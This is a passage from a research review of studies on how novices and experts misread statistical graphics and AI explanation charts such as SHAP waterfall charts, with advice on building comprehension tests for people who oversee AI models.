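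Even among people who took their time, those with a degree did better on both tasks than those who hadn't finished high school. Participants over 45 did worse than those under 30. People who used a phone or tablet scored lower than people at a desktop computer, which could matter if overseers take a test at their desks but check alerts on their phones.

Many participants rushed through the statements, which were the harder task. Rice and colleagues counted anyone who averaged under five seconds per question as rushing, and 686 people rushed through the statements, compared with 141 for the estimates. The statements came first, so tiredness is an unlikely cause. The researchers suspect frustration, though they point out that ticking boxes for the statements is also quicker than typing numbers for the estimates.

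The scoring hid some of this. An unticked statement counted as "false", and two of the five statements were false, so a person could get two right by ticking nothing. Those two statements had the highest accuracy for all three charts. A version for overseers should make them choose an answer for every statement.

People may struggle with a chart partly because they have never seen one like it. In *Exposure to Common Data Visualization Types Among the U.S. Adult Population*, Rice, du Toit and colleagues (2026) showed 1,168 adults the names and small icons of sixteen chart types and asked whether they had seen a chart like each one. Over 85% said they had seen bar, pie, line and grouped bar charts. Fewer than half said they had seen heat maps, box plots or dots with error bars.

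Education again mattered. People with a postgraduate education recognised 28 percentage points more of the chart types than people who hadn't finished high school, after the researchers accounted for age, income and other differences. Overseers are probably better educated than the average adult, so they have probably seen more of these charts.

But people who have seen a type of chart may not be able to read it. A heat map in statistics is often a grid of coloured cells, so someone who knows that kind may still be puzzled by one laid over a photograph. The survey also did not cover network diagrams, the everyday charts most similar to attribution graphs.

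### Tests of the reader instead of the graphic

When someone misreads a chart, the cause may be the chart itself or the person's general ability to read charts. Chart-literacy tests measure that ability. The best known is the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), which has 53 questions about twelve kinds of chart. Some questions involve reading a single value, and others involve identifying a trend or a correlation. A short version, mini-VLAT, has one question for each kind of chart. Another test, CALVI, adds trick questions to test whether people think critically about what a chart shows.

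Each chart in VLAT shows different data. As Rice and colleagues point out, this makes the test unsuitable for comparing how well two charts present the same information. If people do better on VLAT's pie chart than on its scatterplot, the pie chart may have had easier data.

A literacy test such as VLAT is more useful when given alongside a comprehension test. Suppose half of a bank's loan officers misread its waterfall chart. If most of those officers also score poorly on VLAT, general training in reading charts might help. If they score well, the bank should examine the chart itself or what the officers know about SHAP. VLAT can't replace the comprehension test because it has no questions about waterfall charts or SHAP values.

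### Testing different levels of understanding

People can understand a chart in one way but not in another. In *How to evaluate data visualizations across different levels of understanding*, Burns, Xiong and colleagues (2020) adapted six levels of understanding from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme teachers use to plan lessons and exams. They wrote one question for each level and tested the questions with 60 online participants on three pairs of charts, each showing the same data in an original design and a redesign.

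One of the originals was a chart of COVID-19 cases in five counties, which the health department of the US state of Georgia published and later retracted. The designers had sorted the dates by number of cases instead of chronologically, so at first glance cases seemed to fall steadily from left to right. The redesign put the dates in order and gave each county its own section.

| Level | What participants did | Original compared with redesign |
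|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Found particular values | More correct answers with the redesign |
| Comprehension | Described what the chart showed | Redesign viewers tended to mention counties more often |
| Application | Calculated the difference between two values | No clear difference |
| Analysis | Described how cases changed over time | Over 60% saw two peaks with the redesign, but only one person did with the original |
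| Synthesis | Predicted cases for the next day | Same average prediction |
| Evaluation | Made an argument based on the chart | No clear difference |

The first and third rows summarise all three pairs of charts, and the rest concern the COVID-19 pair.

No one who saw the original gave any sign of noticing that the dates were out of order. The redesign clearly helped people see how cases had changed, but it didn't noticeably change what they argued. People in both groups most often argued for "opening up", usually on the grounds that cases were falling, even though the redesign showed them rising in several counties. Perhaps people already had opinions about reopening and paid little attention to the chart.

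A redesign can also reduce comprehension at one level. For a chart about immigration to Canada, people who saw the original were more likely to describe the trend correctly than people who saw the redesign.

These comparisons were exploratory, and only about 30 people saw each version of a chart, so a result of "no clear difference" doesn't rule out a real but modest effect. The method is still useful, because testing only whether people could read values from the charts would have missed most of what happened with the COVID-19 chart.

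It is less certain whether easy questions can stand in for harder ones. Burns and colleagues found that people who could read values were better at subtracting them, but no better at describing trends. In a far larger sample, Rice and colleagues found that people who estimated more values correctly also judged more statements correctly. Being able to read values probably helps people answer harder questions, but people who read values well can still do poorly on those questions.

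For the bank's waterfall chart, a knowledge question might ask how much debt contributed (0.10), and an application question how much missed payments and debt contributed together (0.35). A synthesis question might ask for the predicted risk if the applicant had missed no payments, which the officer can't work out from the chart. An evaluation question might ask whether a colleague should review the application, with reasons from the chart. An officer who answers the first two questions correctly may still answer 0.22 to the synthesis question and then use that number to justify a decision.

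## Comprehension tests of statistical graphics with expert readers

Many people who misread the hurricane cone had never learned how forecasters draw it. Overseers usually know their own field well and may read charts every day, so we might expect them to make fewer mistakes. Much of the research on expert readers uses error bars, the thin lines above and below an average on a chart. Error bars make a fair test because scientists draw them in their own papers, so unfamiliarity can't explain their mistakes.

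### Bars that look alike

An error bar can show a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval. The standard deviation measures how much individual measurements vary. The standard error measures how uncertain the average is, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of measurements. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the average. If researchers repeated a study many times and drew a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average.

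In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) invited researchers who had published journal articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to a website that displayed two averages with error bars. The 473 respondents adjusted the figure until they judged the averages just far enough apart to be significantly different (p < 0.05), meaning that if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time.

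When the averages come from two separate, large groups, the task has an exact answer. If each average has a standard error of $s$, the difference between them has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so it becomes significant at

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 2.77s$$

Confidence intervals reach 1.96$s$ from each average, so at this distance they still overlap. Standard error bars reach only $s$, which leaves a gap between them. A tempting rule is to move the averages until the bars just touch, but this gives the wrong answer for both kinds of bar:

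| Bars that just touch | Distance between averages | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence intervals | 3.92$s$ | 0.006 |
| Standard error bars | 2$s$ | 0.16 |

The rule is too strict for confidence intervals and too lenient for standard error bars. Belia and colleagues concluded that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance and did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars. Many also did not realize that it matters whether the two averages come from separate groups or from the same people measured twice.

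### Bars that don't fit the question

Suppose ten people weigh between 60 and 100 kg, and each loses about 2 kg on a diet. The error bars for their average weight before and after the diet will overlap almost completely, even though everybody lost weight, because the ten people's weights differ so much. To judge the diet, a reader needs an error bar for the change in each person's weight, which nobody can work out from the other two bars.

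Schütz and Gegenfurtner (2025), in *Within-subject confidence intervals for pairwise differences in scatter plots*, tested whether scientists recognise this problem. Their 72 participants had a master's degree or a PhD and an average of 8.6 years of research experience. Each participant saw 16 plots of paired measurements, x and y, each with a sentence explaining which error bars it contained. For each plot, they judged whether x differed significantly from zero, whether y did, and whether x and y differed from each other, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown".

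Some plots had x and y in two columns, with a line connecting each pair of measurements. Others were scatter plots, with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical. The results below are for the question of whether x and y differed.

| Layout | Error bars | Answered "yes" or "no" | Correct among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns | One for x, one for y | 68% | 48% |
| Scatter plot | One for x, one for y | 25% | 38% |
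| Columns | For the difference | 74% | 84% |

In the first two rows, the error bars do not show whether x and y differ, so "unknown" is the sensible answer. Most participants gave it for the scatter plot, but only about a third did for the columns. The same people saw both layouts, so lack of knowledge alone can't explain the gap. They seem to have understood the limits of the error bars but did not apply this when the layout was more familiar or made the comparison look easier.

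The participants did much better when the error bars matched the question. Over 93% of their definite answers about x or y alone were correct. When Schütz and Gegenfurtner added a third, diagonal error bar for the difference to a scatter plot, accuracy on the question about the difference rose to 85%. The diagonal bar makes it easier to follow Cumming and Finch's advice in *Inference by Eye* (2005) to look for bars that relate directly to the effect of interest.

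These figures may overstate how well scientists in general understand such graphics. People started the survey 165 times but finished it only 72 times, and those who found the questions hard may have been more likely to give up.

### A precise average of very different people

An error bar can also mislead experts about how much individuals vary. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points on average and a placebo lowers it by 5, with a standard deviation of 15 in both groups. A chart could show each group's 95% confidence interval or its 95% prediction interval. The prediction interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the average (*Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty*, 2020) and covers about 95% of individuals if the results follow a bell curve.

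| People in each group | Confidence interval, drug | Confidence interval, placebo | Prediction interval, drug | Prediction interval, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 to 12.9 | 2.1 to 7.9 | −19.4 to 39.4 | −24.4 to 34.4 |
| 900 | 9.0 to 11.0 | 4.0 to 6.0 | −19.4 to 39.4 | −24.4 to 34.4 |
| 10,000 | 9.7 to 10.3 | 4.7 to 5.3 | −19.4 to 39.4 | −24.4 to 34.4 |

(A negative number means that blood pressure rose.)

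With 10,000 people in each group, the confidence intervals are short and far apart, so the drug may look as if it helps nearly everyone. But if we picked one person at random from each group, the one on the drug would have the larger fall only about 59% of the time. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) points out that researchers can make confidence intervals as small as they like by increasing the sample size. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average, but the patients still differ from one another as much as before.

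Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023), in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, ran three randomised experiments on whether medical professionals, professional data scientists and university faculty confuse uncertainty about an average with variation between individuals. Participants saw the same scientific findings with the uncertainty, the variation or both, then answered questions about how large and important the findings were. Those who saw only the uncertainty, which is what scientists usually show, could significantly overestimate the effects of treatments. Showing both made participants' perceptions more accurate and, on average, left their other impressions of the findings unchanged.

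An overseer could make the same mistake with a chart of average SHAP values. In the earlier loan example, where each applicant's value for missed payments was either +0.25 or about −0.013, the average absolute contribution was 0.025. With 10,000 applicants, a 95% confidence interval around that average would run from about 0.024 to 0.026. A data scientist could reasonably call this estimate of the average precise, but no applicant has a contribution near 0.025.

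### More training, slightly fewer errors

The experts in these experiments may simply have needed more training in statistics. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies, with over 15,000 participants in total, of how students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians interpret statistical results. Many of the questions were about written results rather than graphics, but they covered ideas that people need to interpret error bars.

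In one study, participants judged six false statements about a statistically significant result, such as the claim that it proved the researcher's hypothesis. Among people who taught research methods, 80% accepted at least one statement as true, as did 90% of research psychologists and all of the psychology students. Training may therefore have helped a little.

These percentages make the participants' performance look worse than it was, because one mistake was enough to count against a participant. If answers are independent, someone with a 77% chance of judging each statement correctly has about a 79% chance of making at least one mistake across six statements. Most of the instructors may therefore have rejected most of the statements.

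In another study, Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. Their scores barely correlated with experience (r = 0.04). The scoring was again strict, but that doesn't explain why experienced researchers did no better than beginners.

Statistical training may even encourage some errors. One study in the review gave published researchers two similar sets of results, only one of which was statistically significant. Among researchers shown the results as confidence intervals, 95% of those who did not mention significance in their interpretation correctly described the results as similar, compared with 40% of those who did. The researchers chose whether to mention significance, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but a reader who had never heard of statistical significance would be unlikely to make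 this mistake.

Lytsy and colleagues also found errors in the tests themselves. One study asked what a p-value means and offered three answers. None matched the usual definition, but the researchers marked one as correct. A bank could easily have the same problem if the data scientists who made its SHAP chart also wrote the answer key for the comprehension test. Someone outside the team should check the key before the bank uses it to score loan officers.

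### Deciding whether to stop a clinical trial

Overseers have to make decisions from graphics as well as interpret them. *Influence of data display formats on physician investigators' decisions to stop clinical trials* (Elting, Martin and colleagues, 1999) studied such decisions with 34 physicians who ran trials at a cancer centre in Texas. Such physicians look at early results informally during a trial. If one treatment seems clearly better, they may stop to run an unplanned statistical test, because it is usually unethical to keep giving patients the worse treatment.

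Each physician saw what appeared to be early results from four unrelated trials, presented as a table, a pie chart, a stacked bar graph and an icon display, in which each patient was a small block. For each trial, the physician decided whether to stop for an analysis or enrol more patients.

All four displays used the same data, apart from which treatment was better. The better treatment worked for 88% of patients and the other for 62%, a difference that Elting and colleagues considered large enough to justify stopping the trial every time. None of the physicians noticed that the data were the same, and six volunteered that the data were so different that comparing the displays was meaningless.

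| Format | Correct decisions | Physicians who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Icon display | 82% | 0 |
| Table | 68% | 21 |
| Pie chart | 56% | 5 |
| Stacked bar graph | 56% | 8 |

(The paper's abstract gives 43% for the bar graph, but no whole number of physicians out of 34 makes 43%. The 56% in the main text also fits the totals for junior and senior physicians.)

The icon display led to the most correct decisions (82%), but nobody preferred it, and eight physicians expressed "considerable contempt" for it. If each physician had used only their favourite format, and had done as well with it as the group did, about 63% of decisions would have been correct.

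That comparison probably exaggerates the downside of following their preferences. Most of the physicians preferred the table, and the gap between it and the icon display could be due to chance (p = 0.17). There is stronger evidence that the pie chart and bar graph did worse than the icon display (p = 0.03 for each), and 13 of the 34 physicians preferred one of those two.

The wording of the table mattered too. Among physicians who saw a table of success rates, 47% stopped the trial, compared with 93% of those who saw the same results as failure rates. One possible reason is that a success rate of 88% doesn't look enormously better than one of 62%, whereas a failure rate of 38% is more than three times one of 12%. A bank that shows "chance of repayment" instead of "chance of default" might change its loan officers' decisions in a similar way.

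Professors and associate professors were right 71% of the time and assistant professors 60%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 34 physicians, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of experience.

The experiment also had a serious flaw as a test of good judgement, because stopping was always the correct decision. A display that alarmed every physician into stopping would have scored 100%. Elting and colleagues acknowledge that icon displays could make people overreact to unimportant differences, and that their experiment could not check for this. Anyone who adapts the experiment for overseers should include cases in which nothing is wrong. Otherwise, a heatmap might score well just because its red patches make people suspicious of everything.

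### What professionals say they prefer

Professional habits may explain why the physicians disliked icon displays. Elting and colleagues report that nurses, students and allied healthcare workers often preferred such displays in other studies, while physicians considered them unacceptable. Elting and colleagues also suggest that clinicians who choose their own format may pick the most familiar one, which in medicine is the table.

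*Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* reports a similar pattern. Researchers asked professionals whether several ways of showing uncertainty were easy to interpret. The overall preference for box plots came mainly from research scientists, most of whom thought the message was clear. Other professional groups had no consistent view on them. An organisation that consulted only its scientists could therefore choose a chart that works less well for everyone else.

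In that study, professionals most often responded that confidence intervals gave a clear message. But researchers and clinicians misread confidence intervals in many of the studies that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed. Those studies involved different people and tasks, so they don't show whether the professionals who called the intervals clear understood them.

Complaints about a graphic deserve more attention than praise, at least when they concern confusion rather than taste. *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians’ Understanding of Measurement Error* describes a study in which teachers saw the uncertainty in test scores as blur or as differences in colour. Most found these formats confusing, and the formats either didn't affect their decisions or made their interpretation worse. But the physicians did well with a format they disliked. Testers should therefore ask people why they dislike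 a graphic before dropping it.

### Which errors expertise removes

Few of these studies gave the same questions to experts and to people with no training, so they can't measure exactly how much expertise helps. But the experts' mistakes varied by task. Scientists almost never went wrong when checking one error bar against zero, which researchers do constantly and which requires only the information in the bar. A fraud analyst who uses waterfall charts every day will probably become just as reliable at telling which inputs raised a score.

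Experts had more trouble when they had to remember something the graphic did not show, such as what kind of bar it used or whether the measurements were paired. Practice may not fix this. Someone who mistakes a confidence interval for the range of individual patients' values may never find out, because the paper still makes sense. A weather forecaster learns within days whether a storm went where she expected, but a loan officer who wrongly thinks a clean payment record would have cut an applicant's risk to 0.22 never sees how that applicant would have done with one.

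Experts can keep making a mistake for years if their work never exposes it. An overseer might, for example, mistake log-odds for probabilities or think that an attribution graph shows everything the model used. The best comprehension questions for experts cover points like these, which are easy to forget and hard to learn from experience. Questions about reading a single value are less useful because experts can usually answer them.

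### Were the tasks too artificial?

These experiments were unlike the experts' normal work. Scientists don't usually have to drag error bars on a website until they look significant. The physicians in the trial experiment took only about 35 seconds per decision, knew that the patients were imaginary, and could not consult a statistician. Five of them asked for p-values, which they could presumably have obtained in a real trial. With more time and help, experts might make far fewer errors.

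In the trial experiment, this objection is stronger against the overall error rate than against the differences between formats. Elting and colleagues concede that an investigator might reasonably refuse to stop a trial after a single look at the data, which would make the physicians' decisions look worse than they were. But the same caution would apply to all four formats, so it can't explain why the physicians stopped the trial more often with the icon display than with the bar graph.

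The effect of wording may shrink in real hospitals. The review *The effects of information framing on the practices of physicians* concluded that other influences on doctors' decisions can easily change or even cancel the effect, and that its impact on actual clinical practice is unknown. A loan officer also has the applicant's file and the bank's rules, either of which might prevent a misread chart from causing a bad decision. An overseer who has only the graphic has no such safeguards.

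Some of the errors also concern judgements that experts have to make in their work. When one result is significant and another is not, researchers may wrongly conclude that the two differ. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* checked 513 published articles for this mistake and found that 157 (31%) contained at least one comparison where researchers could have made it. Such comparisons therefore occur in real research, where scientists have months to write and can ask colleagues for help, as well as in psychologists' surveys.

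A short artificial test is therefore better for choosing between two versions of a graphic than for estimating how often overseers will misread either one at work. To estimate that rate, the tester would need to give overseers their usual time, case files and access to colleagues, and mix the test cases in with ordinary ones.

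## Quizzes and prediction tasks on AI explanation graphics with general participants

Researchers have quizzed well over a thousand people, recruited online, about SHAP charts and several alternative designs. Most had little or no training in machine learning, so the results show how novices interpret these charts but are only weak evidence of how overseers would.

### Three ways to draw the same numbers

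Besides a waterfall chart, software can draw the SHAP values for one prediction as a plain bar chart or a force plot. In a plain bar chart, every bar starts from zero. A force plot joins all the bars into one strip, with the inputs that raise the prediction on one side and those that lower it on the other. Waterfall charts and force plots show that the values add up to the prediction, while plain bar charts do not.

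Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested whether this extra information helps. Their 267 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw a model's price predictions for two houses in Boston, based on 12 inputs such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. Each participant saw a different type of chart for each house and answered nine questions about each chart:

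- Two questions concerned importance, such as which input contributed most to the price.
- Four concerned direction, such as whether an input raised or lowered the price.
- Three concerned addition, such as the combined effect of two inputs.

The table converts the study's regression results into the chance that a typical participant answered correctly.

| Questions | Bar chart | Waterfall chart | Force plot |
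|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Addition | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The waterfall chart's lead on the addition questions could be due to chance. Participants did worse with the force plot than with the bar chart on the importance and addition questions, but mainly when they saw the force plot first. Those who had already answered questions about another chart did about as well with the force plot.

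Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts, since they are simpler and worked about as well as waterfall charts. That is sensible advice for people who will see one chart once, but it is less certain for a fraud analyst who sees fifty a day. When the waterfall chart came second, participants did slightly better with it than with the bar chart on direction and addition, so a little practice may make its extra information useful.

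The researchers then tried to improve two of the charts. They reversed the waterfall chart, which normally reads from bottom to top, and moved the price-raising inputs in the force plot to the right, where the other charts have them. With 279 new participants, neither redesign scored notably better than its original.

Some of the low scores may be due to the quiz itself. One question asked for the smallest set of inputs that would put the price above a certain figure "if considered by the model". The researchers rechecked the answers and found that 52% of participants would have been right if the set had not needed to be the smallest.

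The same question has a more serious problem. It asks what the model would predict from only some of its inputs, and the answer key seems to add up their bars. That sum need not equal the prediction, for the same reason that subtracting the missed-payments bar need not give a loan applicant's risk without missed payments. Someone who understood SHAP well might have hesitated over the question. Across both experiments, people who said they knew more about AI scored slightly lower, though the study can't show whether such questions were the reason.

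### Does skill with charts help?

Before the quiz, participants rated their familiarity with charts, their cognitive skills and their knowledge of AI. None of these made much difference to the scores, even when Collaris and colleagues pooled all 546 participants. They conclude that their recommendations apply to everyone, regardless of visual literacy, cognitive skill or experience with AI.

The study's measures are too weak to support that conclusion. The questions on cognitive skill asked whether people enjoy thinking (one item was "Thinking is not my idea of fun"), not how well they do it. The questions on familiarity asked whether people had made a lot of graphs, but someone can make graphs for years without reading them carefully. Every participant had a degree, so the study could not compare graduates with people without degrees.

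Xuan and colleagues included a short test of graph reading in their 2024 study. Unexpectedly, people who read ordinary graphs better did slightly worse on questions that the AI explanations answered (a correlation of −0.20), and no better or worse on questions that the explanations left open. More educated participants did better on both kinds. Neither study shows whether using such charts at work helps, because neither recruited people who use them there.

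### Better understanding, less trust

People who understand a chart of a bad model should trust the model less. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a model that recommended whether to give people loans. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and was heavily biased, recommending loans for 24% of men but only 1.4% of women in a test set.

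In the main comparison, 438 people each saw one of six chart designs:

- SHAP waterfall charts and force plots.
- LIME, which fits a simple model to cases similar to the one in question and shows each input's weight as a bar, next to the predicted probabilities.
- ELI5, a table of contributions with coloured rows.
- Ceteris-Paribus profiles, which have one graph per input showing how the model's output would change if only that input changed.
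- Anchors, which give a rule such as "if education is below this level, the model nearly always says no".

Everyone saw the same seven scenarios. One compared a man and a woman whose inputs differed only in sex, and only one of them got the loan. Participants answered comprehension questions about whether the model would approve the loan, which input had the most predictive power, and which inputs pushed the model towards "yes" or "no". They also answered questions about whether the model was fair and whether they would trust it to decide on loans for themselves and others. The table shows average total scores, on a different scale in each column.

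| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Participants scored much higher on comprehension with the four charts that show each input's contribution directly than with the two that leave readers to work it out. Scores for the force plot were almost as high as for the waterfall chart, unlike in the first house-price experiment. Perhaps a force plot is easier to read with five inputs than with twelve, or seven scenarios gave people time to get used to it.

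People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, but comprehension accounted for only about 8% of the variation in trust (r = −0.28). Perceived bias seems to explain this relationship. People with higher comprehension scores saw more bias, and people who saw more bias trusted the model less. Once the analysis controlled for perceived bias, comprehension no longer predicted trust.

A correlation like this could have other causes, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments in which they changed the chart or the model and compared separate groups. The results below are differences between group averages, in standard deviations.

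| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added explicit contributions to Ceteris-Paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Kept the unfair model but drew its chart in a way meant to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first two rows are reassuring because people were more suspicious of an unfair model when the chart was clearer, and they trusted a fairer model more. The first row also suggests that the clearer chart caused the loss of trust, though it doesn't prove that the chart did so by improving comprehension.

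The last row is more worrying, because the more complicated chart made people trust a biased model more while their comprehension scores hardly changed. A bank that tested both charts with only the comprehension questions would have had little reason to prefer one. To find the difference, it would also need to ask about the model's flaw, for example whether the model would treat a woman differently from an otherwise identical man.

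The study's measure of perceived bias is too crude for that purpose because it partly relied on whether people thought the model included "potentially discriminating factors". Anyone who sees "sex" in a list of inputs can say yes without understanding the chart, and some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory for this reason. The model's bias was also a kind that most people have heard of. An overseer might read the chart correctly and still miss a less familiar flaw.

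Personal interest mattered more than any change to the charts. People trusted the model far more (by 1.26 standard deviations) when they thought it would give them a loan, or when they agreed that it should refuse them one. This effect may be weaker for loan officers, who aren't the applicants, but an officer who already agrees with the model's decision may still be slow to notice what is wrong with it.

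### What the chart doesn't say

For one question in the house-price quiz, participants had to say what would happen to the predicted price if a certain input increased. The correct answer was "you cannot tell", but 91% said that the price would rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants used common sense. Most people would expect a higher crime rate to lower house prices, which may be true, but the chart doesn't show that the model works this way.

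In a 2024 quiz, Xuan and colleagues measured this over-interpretation by separately scoring statements that could be judged true or false from the explanation and statements that could not. The explanations were the bar chart of input importance, the model itself (as an equation or a decision tree), a decision surface (a map of how the prediction changes with two inputs), and a counterfactual (a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse the prediction).

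| Explanation | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | About 24% |
| Bar chart | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | About 27% |

(The approximate figures come from the study's regression coefficients.)

Someone guessing at random among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. Participants did worse than that on the open statement for three of the four explanations, so the wrong answer must have seemed right to them.

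People who did well on the settled statements were no better than others at recognising the open ones. A single combined score would therefore hide the problem, because a reader who got every settled statement right and every open one wrong would look average. Ratings would be even more misleading, because participants found the decision surface and the bar chart easier to understand than the other two explanations. A designer who relied on ratings would have chosen the two that people were most likely to over-interpret.

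The exact order of the four explanations is less reliable because each had its own open statement, and some were probably more tempting than others. Many people would believe the bar chart's statement, about body mass index, insulin and diabetes, without seeing any chart. A tester could reduce this problem by including inputs with no obvious effect, such as "account type C". If readers still said that increasing such an input would raise the prediction, the idea would more likely have come from the chart.

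### How people fill the gaps

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training to find out how they arrive at such answers. Each looked at three explanations of the score a model gave a credit card customer who wanted a higher limit: a chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which are essentially the Ceteris-Paribus profiles from the loan study.

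The interviewers asked the same four questions about each explanation, although none of them contained enough information to answer all four. Participants rarely said that information was missing, and instead made plausible assumptions about how the explanation worked. Four of the nine participants thought that if an input had lowered the score, its value must be too low. Seven thought that the inputs in the counterfactual must have mattered most to the original score. All nine used the shape or size of the ICE curves to judge which inputs mattered most.

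In the loan study, Kaufman and colleagues taught participants that a curve with larger swings meant a more influential input, while Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi treated the same inference as an error. Both interpretations are defensible because "influential" has two meanings. Suppose a model's score depends heavily on how often customers pay on time, and one customer's payment record is average. The curve for payments will be steep because a change in the record would change the score a lot. But the customer's actual record may have contributed almost nothing to the score, because it is no better or worse than other people's. Quiz writers need to specify which meaning they intend, or they will mark reasonable answers wrong.

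Showing people more charts didn't solve the problem. The interviewers put all three explanations side by side, which together answered every question, but participants tended to stick with the one they found most intuitive. One participant, who had wrongly used the ICE curves to rank the inputs, saw a similar ranking in the SHAP chart and took this as proof that the curves were the right chart to use. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable chart didn't reliably help either. It gave people the right information but didn't explain why their earlier reading was wrong.

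### Warning readers about a chart's limits

The researchers then built a chatbot called Explanation Navigator. If someone looking at ICE curves asks which input mattered most, the chatbot first explains why the curves can't show this, and then displays a chart that can.

They tested it with 316 people, who each worked with either SHAP charts or ICE curves. One group saw only the charts and a short note on what they showed. Another had a limited chatbot that explained why a chart didn't contain the answer to a question but offered no alternative. The third had the full chatbot. People in both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then took a quiz about two new applicants without the chatbot. The table shows how often people answered correctly when the chart contained the answer, and how often they recognised when it did not.

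| Group | SHAP chart, answerable questions | SHAP chart, unanswerable questions | ICE curves, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and note | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limited chatbot | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full chatbot | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

(For two of the SHAP groups, the overall accuracy given in the paper does not match these percentages.)

The full chatbot more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised. Their scores on answerable questions also rose, so they hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. They were also working from memory, so they had learned something about the charts themselves.

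Part of the gain might come from spending longer on the task, since the chatbot groups took about 16 minutes in total and the group without a chatbot took 10. Time can't explain the gap between the two chatbots, because people spent almost the same time with each. Telling people that a chart can't answer their question seems to work better when they also see where the answer is.

The researchers had also interviewed people about these types of explanation beforehand, and they gave the chatbot a list of common misreadings to watch for. The quiz then asked about much the same misreadings. A bank would not have this advantage. For a new kind of graphic, someone would first have to find out how people misread it, which is a good reason to run a comprehension test early. Loan officers with a queue of cases may also ask the chatbot far fewer than ten questions.

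A simpler remedy would be a fixed warning under the SHAP chart, such as "This chart does not show what would happen if a value changed". The group without a chatbot had a note about what the chart showed, but nobody tested a warning of this kind. Even with the full chatbot, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

Ratings would not have shown most of the improvement. The full chatbot made no statistically significant difference to how easy people said the explanations were to understand. People who used the limited chatbot understood the SHAP chart better than people without a chatbot but rated it as less detailed, presumably because they had become more aware of what it left out.

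### Heatmaps and hidden shortcuts

Changing a heatmap's colours may not make it easier to use. Labarta and colleagues showed participants heatmaps in several colour schemes. People with visual impairments performed about as well as the other participants but were less confident. A colour scheme intended to be more accessible did not close this gap in confidence, and sometimes widened it.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues used a prediction task to test whether people need an explanation at all. They made a set of artificial images, called Two4Two, that shows two kinds of invented animal. They could plant a bias in the images, for example by giving one kind of animal a certain colour more often, so that a model trained on them would learn to use colour as a shortcut. This let them measure which attributes the model really used and compare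 them with what 240 participants thought it used.

The simplest condition showed participants only example images with the model's predictions. The explanation method that described the model in terms of concepts did worse than this baseline. The other method, which altered images to change the model's prediction, did about as well as the baseline overall and helped people identify some attributes more accurately.

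The newer quizzes lack this baseline. Collaris and colleagues, and Kaufman and colleagues, compared charts only with other charts, so their results show which chart people read best but not whether any chart is better than none. A bank could test this by giving some loan officers twenty past applications with the model's scores and no charts, then asking them to predict the score for a new applicant. If they did as well as officers who had charts, the charts would not be helping officers predict the model's scores, however well the officers with charts did on a quiz.

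The Explanation Navigator interviews also included a small prediction task. Participants saw the explanations for one applicant and had to predict the score of another. All nine assumed that the first applicant's ICE curves also applied to the second. They may not, because a model can respond differently to the same change for different applicants. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this mistake is, but an overseer who learned about a model from a few cases could easily make it.

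### AI-written text beside the chart

If people struggle with a chart, a language model could explain it to them in words. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this with 128 people and seven scenarios, which included SHAP, LIME and heatmap-style graphics. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an explanation of each graphic, using the graphic itself and some background information. Participants rated how well they understood the AI system and how much they trusted it, sometimes with the text and sometimes without.

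The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. A rise of 0.35 is equivalent to about a third of the ratings going up by one point. The effect was modest, but it appeared in all seven scenarios, and the researchers had preregistered the experiment. People with the least experience of such graphics gained the most.

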